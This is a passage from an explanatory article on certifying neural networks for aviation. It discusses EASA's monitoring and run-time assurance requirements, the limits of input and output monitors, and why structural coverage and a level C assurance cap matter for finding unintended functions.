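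To argue innocuity, developers must identify the parts of the network that the requirements don't call for and limit what those parts can do. Both are easy with three neurons, but in a large image network most neurons contribute a little to many answers, and nobody can sort them into necessary and unnecessary ones. Developers can then show innocuity only by limiting the errors of the whole network, which they already had to do to show correctness. Still, the three properties require developers to argue that extra functions are harmless, whereas a developer who follows a list of testing activities might never address the issue.

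### Monitors and backups

Evidence about a network's internal workings is weak, so developers can try to contain its failures from outside. EASA wants systems to monitor during operation whether inputs stay within the operational design domain, whether outputs stay within their permitted limits, and whether confidence in the output is high enough. The system also has to record enough data for investigators to reconstruct what it did.

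An input monitor can completely solve the altitude network's problem. If the engineers trained the network on flights at or below 5,000 feet and declare only that range as its domain, a monitor that rejects higher altitudes also rejects every pair that turns on h3. The network is exact on every input the monitor accepts, but the monitor accepts only a quarter of the original domain.

An output monitor that rejects negative distances is less effective, because it would catch only just over half of the aircraft pairs on which the network exceeds its tolerance. In these pairs both aircraft are above 5,000 feet, and the network always returns a negative number.

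Even the input monitor is hard to build for camera images. EASA notes that some parameters of the domain have to be defined by their meaning, especially in computer vision. A monitor that recognises light fog or a worn sign may itself need a trained network, and the safety argument must then account for that network's errors. The third monitor has a related weakness, because networks can be highly confident when they are wrong.

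In *run-time assurance*, one of the ways to reduce risk covered in the US research report, a simpler system takes over when a monitor detects that the main one has left its safe limits. Engineers can write this backup and the switch as ordinary software, trace every line, and measure its coverage up to level A. Safety Nets for collision avoidance similarly use a traceable table that overrides the network wherever the two disagree.

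Whether a safe backup exists depends on the task. A taxiing aircraft can usually stop, but one about to touch down can't. The monitor must also recognise the failure. If the sign reader misses a "do not enter" sign, its output is the same as for a taxiway with no sign, so a monitor that checks only the output can't detect the error. The system needs a second source of information, such as an airport map showing the aircraft's position, or an attentive pilot. If the map is good, however, it is unclear how much the network adds.

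### The argument over these substitutes

In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) explains that engineers may find it difficult to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by refining requirements, as they do for conventional systems. It argues that the amount of evidence should depend on the risk and on how much people rely on the system. Some applications could reduce existing risks in ways that conventional methods can't. Refusing them all because nobody can trace their weights would then leave those risks in place.

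Traditional software certification was never a guarantee either. A trace can be wrong, and the committee behind DO-178B introduced structural coverage only as a feasible way to increase confidence. Together, controlled data, tests across the domain and monitoring can be seen as a similar compromise.

But structural coverage doesn't depend on what the engineers thought of in advance, an advantage the substitutes mostly lack. A coverage tool reports the line that silences the gear alarm even if nobody imagined it existed. Coverage of the operational design domain, the requirements-based tests and the input monitor all start from conditions that people wrote down, so they can miss a fault that depends on a condition nobody listed.

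Adversarial tests and explanations could find such a fault, since both start from the network, but EASA's objectives for them are the least specific. They contain no counterpart to the level C requirement that tests cover 100 percent of statements, so an assessor would never have to conclude that the search for unintended functions was inadequate. This doesn't matter much at level D, where DO-178C doesn't require a search for unintended functions in ordinary software either. It does matter from level C upwards, which makes it easier to understand why the draft standard has a cap at level C. SAE International and EUROCAE present the cap as a safeguard against the uncertainties of a new technology.

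Lowering the required assurance level because a system has a net safety benefit would weaken the safeguard against unintended functions. Suppose a system prevents ten accidents for each one it causes. The overall benefit may justify using it, but the unintended function that causes the one accident is still there, and a lower assurance level requires fewer people to look for it.
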